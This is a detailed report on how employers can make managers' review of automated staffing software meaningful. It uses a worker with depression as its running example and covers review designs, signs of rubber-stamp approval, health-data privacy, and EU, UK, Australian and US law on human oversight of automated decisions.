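Ana's need to avoid nights will not change in the next three minutes, so her manager can account for it when reviewing the weekly roster, and the faster software can treat it as a fixed limit. The manager would then have to step in during a shift only when something new happens, such as a worker crying at the loading station.

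Large teams make any form of review harder. Managers in US logistics warehouses supervised about 10 workers each in 2012 and almost twice as many in 2020. An Amazon shift supervisor in Oregon told Bloomberg Businessweek that he wanted to get to know the hundreds of people who reported to him but spent his days scrambling. Alicia Boler Davis, who then ran Amazon's fulfilment centres, hoped more automation would let managers spend most of their time on safety and people. That could happen only if the company doesn't use the time saved to give each manager a bigger team.

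Research on assisted decisions gives little reason to assume that having a manager approve every recommendation improves results. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with an algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them. A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. A manager who knows about an employee's bereavement may have more to add than the typical participant in these studies, but the results are still a good reason to be selective about what managers review.

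#### Flagged review

In the 80 minutes it takes to spend 30 seconds on each of 160 recommendations, a manager could instead spend five minutes on each of 16, which is long enough to ask the worker a question. For this longer review, software could flag recommendations that involve a short rest between shifts, a sixth day in a row, the first week back after leave or a sharp change in somebody's usual pattern.

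None of those rules would flag Ana, whose record looks ordinary, so managers and workers need to be able to flag cases themselves. The employer should also have managers review a few unflagged assignments chosen at random. If they would change 4 of 40, the flags are probably missing many assignments that need changing, although a sample that small gives only a rough estimate.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises two studies of personal finance that show how flags can succeed or fail. Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied an automated adviser that alerts investors when their portfolio drifts too far from their target and lets them decide what to do. Investors who used it paid more attention to drift, rebalanced more often and earned higher returns. They lost very little by making the decision themselves instead of having it automated. Ben-David and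 colleagues (2025) studied an app that warns customers when their bank balance is about to fall below zero. Many customers ignored the warning even though acting on it would have saved them a fee, and simpler messages got more responses.

The investment adviser sends its alert to the person whose money is at stake. Staffing software could similarly let Ana set a limit, such as two nights a month, and message her when a draft roster exceeds it. She could then ask for a change before the roster is final, and her manager would not have to remember her limit.

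#### Selective advice

Software can also leave some decisions entirely to the manager. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online game in which 1,083 people each decided whether to hire 25 fictitious applicants. Participants saw the role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm saw only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the applicants for engineering were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications. A rational person using either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

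The best decision for an algorithm working alone differed from the best advice to give a person. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so the algorithm's best guess was to hire them. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants could tell were good without help. Only one of the other three applicants was good, so advice designed for the cases where participants were unsure would be to reject type E applicants, and participants could ignore it for engineers.

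| Advice that participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best guess for all applicants, withheld for two personality types | 78.8% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants, withheld for two personality types | 80.1% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants, never withheld | 81.6% |

Withholding some of the advice helped when the algorithm gave its best guess for everyone. Withholding advice brought no further benefit once the advice focused on the doubtful cases, and the difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. With the advice in the fourth row, a perfectly rational person would have made one mistake in 25 decisions, while actual participants made about five. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked,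 and the results were stronger among those who understood it. Managers reading recommendations on a busy floor would probably also need a simple rule.

Applying this design to staffing carries a risk that the game did not have, because the researchers knew exactly what their participants knew, whereas an employer can only guess what its managers know. Suppose five workers have the same recent drop in output, and three of them are too unwell for an extra shift. Their manager knows about two of the three. Software designed to be right as often as possible on its own would advise against the extra shift for all five, which is right for three of them. Software designed around the manager's knowledge would advise assigning it to all five, because two of the three workers not known to be unwell would cope. If the manager then keeps the two known cases off the shift, four of the five decisions are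 right. But if those two workers had told nobody, all three unwell workers would get the extra shift.

When the designer has no such knowledge, McLaughlin and Spiess derive a more cautious rule from the decisions people make without help. In each group of similar cases, the software recommends the opposite of what people chose if that would have been better on average, and otherwise gives no advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the software gives advice only where people were wrong at least half the time. They prove that this rule has the best worst-case result under certain assumptions, including that people are at least as likely to follow advice when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right.

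The rule requires knowing what would have happened under either choice, so it suits decisions about the number of staff better than decisions about who is well enough to work.

Withholding advice can also disclose private information. If the software does so only for workers with health limits, a manager who sees no recommendation for Ana can infer that she has a health limit. Noti and Chen (2023), whom McLaughlin and Spiess cite, found that people rely more on advice when they receive it only some of the time. A manager used to getting no advice in difficult cases might take a recommendation for Ana as a sign that her case is easy.

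#### Corrected forecasts

Managers may know something useful about tomorrow's demand but misjudge how much stock or staff to order in response. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* (Flicker, 2025) proposes a method for this problem called FIND, which uses the manager's past forecasts to convert a new one into a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, and then calculates the best order.

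In a simplified staffing version, suppose a manager forecast that each of ten past shifts would need ten people, and the shifts actually needed 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11. When the manager next forecasts ten, the software treats those ten results as equally likely. If being one person short costs three times as much as having one too many, the cheapest choice is nine people. The manager's knowledge of the day still affects the result, because a forecast of 14 would lead to a larger number, but the software corrects the manager's habit of forecasting too many.

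In eight experiments, FIND outperformed every other ordering method Flicker considered, across a broad range of conditions. In the last four, people received their private information as images, colours or tones instead of numbers, and the method worked just as well. This is encouraging for supervisors who sense that the floor is getting busy but can't explain why. But managers who learn that the software lowers their forecasts may start to inflate them, and the software would then need new data to adjust.

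The method suits decisions about how many people to schedule, because ten past forecasts of Saturday trade with known results are easy to collect. It does not suit Ana's case, because "she isn't sleeping" is not a forecast of demand. Her manager may see only a few such cases in a career, so it would be nearly impossible to collect ten past forecasts about depression with known results.

#### A menu of schedules

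A manager who dislikes the software's schedule may find it easier to choose another than to explain what is wrong. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, describes how the researchers gave San Francisco's school district a range of schedules to choose from when it set its start times. The policymakers could not solve the mathematical problem themselves, but they knew the local priorities, which the researchers did not. As Lian describes it, the system combined an efficient optimiser, a way of generating many varied schedules nearly as good as the best, and an interface for exploring them.

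The algorithms found thousands of reasonable schedules among more than a septillion possibilities, according to the Darden School of Business. The district chose one for the 2021–22 school year. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the change covered all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year in bus costs. The district did not try both a menu of schedules and a single recommendation, so the savings do not show that the menu led to a better choice.

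For staffing, the menu's main advantage is privacy. The manager can pick a schedule without Ana on nights and need not explain the choice to the software or to anyone who reads its log. But the schedules must differ in ways that matter to the manager. On the roster for Ana, Ben and Cai, the two cheapest plans both put Ana on nights, so a menu of those two would give her manager no way to avoid it. The software should look for low-cost schedules that put different people on the hardest shifts, and show only the differences between them, because managers are unlikely to read five complete rosters of 160 assignments.

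*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) adds a language model to the school problem. In a version with ten schools and three possible start times, people who know nothing about optimisation object to a timetable in ordinary words. The language model then changes the underlying mathematical model and produces a new timetable. If Ana's manager wrote "this won't work for Ana", such an assistant should ask which shifts she needs to avoid, but not why, and show the resulting limit before applying it. If the manager volunteers the reason, the chat log becomes a record of Ana's depression, so the employer should delete such messages once the limit is in place.

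#### Combining the designs

These designs work best on different decisions, so an employer can use more than one. It can use corrected forecasts to set the number of staff, a menu to help the manager settle the weekly roster, and flagged review to handle changes during the shift. Workers' limits should apply to all of these decisions.

One arrangement may not suit every manager. Krakowski and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company, varying procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to suit how people think. Sales staff did better with AI when the company tailored these arrangements to them, and could do worse than before when it did not, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Selling drugs is very different from scheduling nurses or packers, but it would be sensible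 to let managers try a design before the company imposes it.

### How to tell when review is failing

#### Managers approve almost everything

A 99% approval rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that the manager has stopped reading them. Very short approval times suggest the latter, since nobody can check a roster in two seconds. The employer could test this more directly by adding 20 deliberately bad recommendations a month to the review queue, such as a shift that starts six hours after the last one ended, and blocking them from taking effect. If the manager catches six of the 20, review is finding about 30% of errors of that kind.

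Planted errors test only whether managers notice problems in the records. To find out whether managers use what they know about people, an independent researcher could ask workers confidentially whether they worked a shift last month that they think harmed their health and, if so, whether their manager knew beforehand that it might. Suppose 12 of 200 workers report such a shift. If nine of them say their manager knew, managers are failing to act or are unable to. If only one does, the main problem is that managers are not hearing about workers' difficulties, and more approval steps would not help.

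Relying on workers' trust in the process instead would be a mistake. Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on financial advice, described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Adding a human adviser to an AI system made customers more willing to follow its advice but did not improve the advice. Customers still gained because the advice was already good. Workers might similarly accept a bad roster more readily because a manager had approved it.

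#### The company sets a target for fewer overrides

Amazon's planners wanted fewer overrides. Overrides may fall because the software has improved, but once the company sets a target, they may also fall because managers have stopped correcting mistakes or now correct them in ways the company doesn't count. According to IT之家, Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some warehouses "hid" hours by editing time records by hand.

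An employer can check whether managers are still making useful changes by comparing overrides with other records from the same period. If overrides fall from 60 to 20 a month while same-day absences rise from 30 to 50, managers may have stopped making those changes. An increase in last-minute swaps would also suggest this, and a growing mismatch between time records and station sign-ins would suggest unrecorded working hours. To improve overrides, the employer could have a second manager review a random sample and judge whether each was reasonable. For overrides about a person's health, the second manager should check only that a valid limit or request existed.

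#### Managers cannot refuse

Some managers at Amazon asked for the heads of their warehouses to have the power to turn the automated staffing controls off, IT之家 reports, which suggests that the power lay elsewhere. To find out whether managers can refuse in practice, an employer should record how long they have before a recommendation takes effect, and how often the software or a senior manager reverses their refusals. It should also check whether managers who refuse more often get worse appraisals. An anonymous question would help here too, asking managers whether they had approved anything in the past month that they believed was wrong. (The law in some places sets its own standards for the reviewer's authority.)

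A reviewer who does not know the workers can make little use of the right to refuse a recommendation. Bloomberg Businessweek describes an Amazon office in Tempe, Arizona, where employees troubleshoot the staffing software for a handful of warehouses at once. This arrangement is sensible for software faults, but if a company also moved staffing review to a central office, the reviewers could not notice that a packer near Seattle had stopped joining her colleagues at lunch.

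#### Reason codes reveal illness

A menu of reasons is an easy way for companies to record why managers override staffing software, but it can expose employees' health information. A code marked "medical" beside an employee's name is a health record that anyone with access to the log can read. A vaguer code such as "personal" does not help if managers use it almost only for health problems, because colleagues will soon work out what it means.

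Two override codes would be enough for most purposes, one for reasons to do with demand and one for reasons to do with a particular worker. The second should cover swaps, training, childcare and requests made without a reason, as well as health. To test whether the codes protect workers' privacy, the employer could ask an occupational health adviser, who already knows which workers have health limits, what share of the workers given the second code have them. If that share is much higher than in the workforce as a whole, the code reveals too much. Free-text boxes are riskier than codes because they let a busy manager type a diagnosis such as "depression".

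#### Only favourites get exceptions

A roster shows the exceptions a manager granted but not those the manager refused. Without a record of requests, a manager who granted 18 exceptions looks generous, even if 17 went to friends. The employer should therefore have workers enter their requests in the system themselves, and should compare how often each manager approves requests from different people and groups.

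Suppose a manager grants 18 of 20 shift-change requests from day-shift workers and 5 of 15 from night-shift workers. The difference is large enough to raise with the manager, although the night shift may be harder to cover. Managers interviewed by Lee and colleagues disagreed about what was fair, so an employer should set out its own rule before accusing anyone of breaking it. The figures also leave out workers who never ask because they expect a refusal. The employer can use a confidential survey to ask whether people needed a change of shift but did not request it.

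### Measuring outcomes and health

Employers should track what happens after managers accept or override recommendations, but simply comparing the two groups can mislead, because managers presumably take workers off shifts when they are already struggling. Suppose 6% of workers whom managers took off a shift go on sick leave within two weeks, compared with 4% of those who worked as recommended. The overrides may still have helped, since 10% of the first group might have gone on sick leave if they had worked the shift.

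The effects on the people who took over the shifts matter just as much. If 7% of them go sick within two weeks, compared with 4% of colleagues with similar recent hours, managers may be protecting one worker by overloading another. The employer could limit how many extra nights anyone takes on in a month, or hire more people. It should not abolish overrides, because that would return the harm to the workers they had protected.

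Because absence records miss people who come to work exhausted, employers could give everyone a short confidential questionnaire every three months about sleep, exhaustion and whether they had enough rest between shifts. It should include workers whose schedules nobody reviewed, since any harm that managers failed to notice will be among them. An outside researcher or the occupational health service could hold the answers and report results only for groups of, for example, ten or more. Managers would then see whether exhaustion was rising in their department without seeing who had reported it.

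If labour costs rise by 1% after the company introduces limits and appeals, and the share of workers reporting severe exhaustion falls from 20% to 15%, it can then consider whether the improvement is worth the money. It should also check departments that had not yet made these changes, because exhaustion may have fallen everywhere after the Christmas rush.

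## What the law requires of human review and health data

When Ana asks to come off nights because of depression, the law may require her employer to adjust her work, limit what it records about her health, and have a person review the software's decisions. These duties come from different statutes, so an employer can meet one and break another. Her employer would be collecting far more than it needed if it demanded her psychiatric records so that a reviewer could decide fairly, but it might put her back on nights by mistake if it recorded nothing.

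At the start of December 2026, the main rules stood as follows:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, ban on emotion recognition at work | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk employment systems | Start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026, and most countries missed it |
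| EU Quality Jobs Act | The Commission hoped to adopt its proposal in early December |
| UK rules on automated decisions | New version in force since February 2026 |
| New South Wales law on digital work systems | Passed in early 2026, with the start left to proclamation |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | In force for employers since 1992 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 |

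### Acting on a limit without the diagnosis

EU equality law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers unless the burden would be disproportionate. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held in HK Danmark, a Danish case, that a long-term illness can count as a disability and that shorter hours can be an accommodation. Ana's depression might qualify as a disability if it lasts, but a few sleepless weeks after a parent's death probably would not, even if the worker were just as exhausted.

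The Working Time Directive fits Ana's case more closely. If a night worker has health problems recognised as connected with night work, the employer must move them to suitable day work whenever possible. Night workers are also entitled to free, confidential health assessments, so a doctor can confirm the problem without telling the employer what it is.

The same directive contains a broader principle that employers should adapt work to the worker. Helme (2025) argues in *The ‘Humanisation of Work’ Principle* that this requires employers to fit schedules to workers' physical and psychosocial needs, with their input, even when an algorithm sets the hours. The Court of Justice has never interpreted the principle, so a worker could try this argument in court, but it is not yet a settled right.

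An employer can't adjust an employee's shifts for health reasons without keeping some record of what the employee needs. The GDPR prohibits employers from processing health data, including data on mental health, unless an exception applies. One exception covers what an employer needs to meet its obligations under employment law. The employer must also collect only what the purpose requires, and a roster needs only an entry such as "no nights until 1 March". Asking the employee to consent to wider use of the data is a weak alternative, because employees often can't freely refuse their employer.

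An entry that leaves out the diagnosis may still fall under the health data rules. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing sensitive facts indirectly can have the same protection as data that state them directly. Ana's night block could therefore count as health data if the company allows blocks only for illness.

The GDPR generally does not cover an unrecorded conversation. Ana's manager can therefore hear about her depression and act on it without creating a health record. The GDPR applies once the manager types it into the override log.

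### When a person must take the decision

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can still ask for a person to intervene, give their own account and contest the result.

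Moving someone from packing to loading for an hour is unlikely to be significant enough for the rule to apply, but losing a third of one's shifts for a month might be. The rule also doesn't cover an advisory system if a manager really makes the decision. European data protection authorities have advised that token review is not enough, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

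In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a staffing system that managers nominally control but almost always follow.

The GDPR is stricter still about automated decisions that use health data, requiring explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. If a fully automated scheduler made a significant decision using Ana's night block, the employer might lack legal grounds to use the very information that protects her. Having a manager make the decision would avoid this problem, provided the manager's role is real.

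#### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined whether humans had a real role in Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts. Software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated the flags, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court concluded that Uber had not shown the human role to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications its reviewers had or how they had assessed each case, and nobody had spoken with the drivers before they lost their accounts. Uber had to show that the review in Kraków made a difference, so the court didn't need to find that nobody there had looked at the files.

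In related rulings the same day, the court treated other processes as automated decisions with significant effects, including Uber's allocation of rides and the fraud scores used by Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers were entitled to meaningful information about how these processes worked. The court rejected the companies' argument that they could withhold everything because disclosure would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply properly.

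To pass this test, an employer would need evidence of who reviewed a decision, what they knew, what they examined and whether the worker could speak to them. A log showing 160 approvals in a shift would be poor evidence. But the rulings do not bind courts in other countries, and they concern drivers' livelihoods rather than single shifts. None involved a reviewer who lacked information about a worker's health.

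### Stronger rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR, but only for people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Under the directive, a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. For other significant decisions, the worker can get an explanation and, in many cases, request a review, and the platform must reply to that request within two weeks. A Deliveroo rider who lost sessions through illness would have somewhere to send a doctor's note, but a two-week wait is too long for a dispute about a shift later that week.

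Platforms must also employ enough staff to oversee their systems and give those staff the training and authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline staff for overriding a decision.

The directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer a worker's health from other data.

Few workers can rely on these rights yet. Only four member states implemented the directive on time, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, points to Lithuania as the fourth. In the 23 countries that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. On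 the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

### The AI Act and work allocation

The European Union's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes certain AI systems as high-risk, which makes them legal but subject to extra duties. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, including those that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and those that monitor or evaluate workers.

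The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain where the line falls. The examples below come from the draft and from the European Commission's website:

| What the software does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks workers for shifts by punctuality, no-shows, declined offers and ratings | High-risk |
| Allocates tasks by the availability workers enter, or by a required licence | Outside the category |
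| Suggests busy areas to couriers, who can ignore the advice without penalty or record | Outside the category |
| Compiles attendance records for managers without scoring anyone | Exempt as preparatory work |

A scheduler that uses only availability and licences can put Ana on nights without being high-risk under the Act, because it takes no account of her as an individual. If a company responded to the complaint about Henry and Henrietta by recording how well each person does each task and assigning work accordingly, its software would probably become high-risk. The Act addresses the misuse of personal information more than its absence. That is reasonable for a law concerned with discrimination, but it does little about the problem of outside information.

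The draft also excludes day-to-day operational decisions that do not materially change a worker's rights, such as the timing of lunch within a shift, but it can cover a significant change to regular hours or the refusal of leave. Fatigue sensors may be high-risk if the employer uses them to evaluate performance, but not if it uses them only for medical or safety reasons.

A system stays in the AI Act's high-risk category even if a human reviews its output. Under the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement takes a decision outside the rule on solely automated decisions. A company with an excellent review process could therefore fall outside that rule and still have to meet every AI Act duty.

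Those duties include designing the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Employers must assign human review to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that these duties do not apply to staffing software until 2 December 2027. The guidelines are not yet final, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year.

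#### Emotion recognition

The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work already applies. According to CDT's *EU AI Act Explainer* (2025), it is the only one of the Act's prohibitions that explicitly concerns employment. The ban is relevant to a growing set of products. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes earbuds, chest straps and headbands built into hard hats whose makers claim the devices reveal employees' mental states.

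The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, but in separate guidelines from February 2025, the Commission gave detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains prohibited. Such inferences are so unreliable that workers lose little from the prohibition.

But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rates. It would not cover software that guessed Ana's mood from the wording of her messages. The GDPR's restrictions on health data could still apply, and the employer would have trouble showing that it needed to make the guess.

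### Proposals for all workers in the EU

A warehouse employee whose hours are set by a simple fixed rule may get little protection from any of these laws, because the employee does not work through a platform, the rule may not count as AI, and a manager may approve the result. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

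They want the Quality Jobs Act to fill these gaps with risk assessments, a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems, regardless of the technology used. They also argue that workers should bargain over a system's design, because hearing about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence. In an OECD experiment they cite, consulting workers at three German firms improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

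The Commission plans to include a chapter on algorithmic management. Even if it publishes the proposal this month, the European Parliament and national governments will have to agree on a text, so the new rights are probably years away.

### The United Kingdom and New South Wales

The UK used to have the same rule on automated decisions as the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it. Employers can now make significant decisions by software alone in many more cases, provided they inform workers and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data, so in the UK, too, adding Ana's condition to the scheduler's inputs would make full automation harder to justify.

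UK equality law may matter more to Ana. An employer must make reasonable adjustments for a disabled worker if it knows, or could reasonably be expected to know, about the disability. What Ana tells her manager can count as the employer's knowledge, so the company might be liable for putting her on nights even though its software had no record of her condition. An employer that stops managers from overriding the software still has this duty but loses the easiest way to meet it.

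In New South Wales, Australia, a work safety law on digital work systems covers algorithms, automation and ordinary software as well as AI. A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system does not put workers' health at risk. It must also consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. Union officials with the required permit can require help to inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

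This duty does not depend on a diagnosis, so it could protect a grieving worker who has no disability. It does not require anyone to review individual decisions. A business could comply by setting lower workloads for everyone, which would help workers who have told nobody they are struggling. But a workload that is safe for most people could still be too much for a struggling worker, and it is unclear how far the new duty would oblige an employer to find that out.

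### Disability law in the United States

No general federal law in the US requires a person to review a staffing decision. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which applies to employers with at least 15 employees, requires reasonable accommodation for a worker's known limitations unless it would cause undue hardship. It lists modified schedules as one possible accommodation. An employee can ask for one without using legal terms, but must connect the request to a medical condition, and the employer may ask for limited evidence if the need is not obvious. The employer can refuse to excuse someone from night shifts if working nights is an essential part of the job.

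The Act also provides a model for sharing an employee's limits without revealing their medical cause. Employers must keep medical information confidential and in separate files, but they may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions and accommodations. For employees who would rather not make a formal request, an employer can also offer blocks that require no reason.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, including disabled people. California's civil rights rules apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems.

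California's privacy rules come closest to defining proper human review. They cover larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters that include the allocation of work. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The requirement to consider other information is promising because it leaves room for facts the software lacks. Workers will get notice and a right to learn how the system was used, but businesses need not let them opt out of automated work allocation if the system works as intended and does not discriminate.

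### What happened when US cities regulated scheduling

Starting in 2015, several US cities and one state passed fair workweek laws, which require employers in some industries to post schedules in advance, pay extra for late changes and allow a minimum rest between shifts. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, interviewed 38 people about how the laws worked: eight regulators, six lawyers who defend employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and 13 workers.

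Many of the problems involved how human decisions were recorded. Employers can avoid the extra pay if the worker requests or agrees to a change, so software includes a field for a reason or a signature. One regulator had seen managers pick whichever reason avoided the payment. Another found that a vendor had set waiving the pay as the default, and workers had to decline that option before they could see the alternative. In Seattle, where an exemption requires a one-to-one conversation, workers told investigators that the conversation never took place, although somebody had ticked the box confirming it.

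Similar records could undermine a rule on human review. If the law requires managers to confirm that they considered a worker's circumstances, vendors will add a checkbox and busy managers will tick it. The Amsterdam court asked for much better evidence of human review than a ticked box.

Software also failed to enforce some rules that seem easy to automate. One manager's program marked shifts that were too close together with a small triangle, which she sometimes overlooked. She wanted the program to block such shifts instead. A hard limit suits minimum rest periods because everyone can agree on when a shift starts and ends. Other rules are ambiguous, and employers' lawyers complained that programmers had to turn them into yes-or-no answers. Some regulators had left rules ambiguous on purpose because they feared that companies would use detailed guidance to find loopholes.

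Employers could not safely rely on vendors' promises. Lynn and colleagues reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised help with labour laws. But a regulator recalled a franchise owner who received more violations than ever before after using software that head office had recommended.

The interviews do not show how common any of this is, and Lynn and colleagues did not speak to software vendors directly. Some participants also saw benefits. Digital records can expose managers who edit time entries, and one lawyer had negotiated smaller settlements by showing that a client had invested in compliance software. Smaller settlements are a mixed benefit for workers, since a company can buy the software and still break the law.

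### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that the policies fail because people defer to poor recommendations, override good ones and often can't tell the two apart. Requiring human oversight can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the recommendation instead of the agency that bought the software or the company that sold it.

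In staffing, a company could install software that overloads employees, give each supervisor 30 seconds to approve its proposals, and cite the supervisor's approval when an employee collapses.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. For an employer, the equivalent would be to test the review process before the software goes live and give workers or their union a say in the result.

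Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but think that oversight can be repaired. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argues for designing institutions that assume overseers may be incompetent or biased and check their work too. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that people serve purposes other than catching errors, such as giving a worker a hearing, explaining a decision or taking responsibility for it. They argue that lawmakers should specify which purposes they want a person to serve, because someone well placed to listen may be poorly placed to correct a calculation.

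Ana's case weakens one part of Green's argument. Much of the evidence against human oversight comes from people who judged the same records as the algorithm, but Ana's manager knows something the records omit. Green's warning about blame still applies. If the company gives the manager no time or authority to act on what they know about Ana's depression, requiring their signature only makes Ana's night-shift assignment look like the manager's choice.
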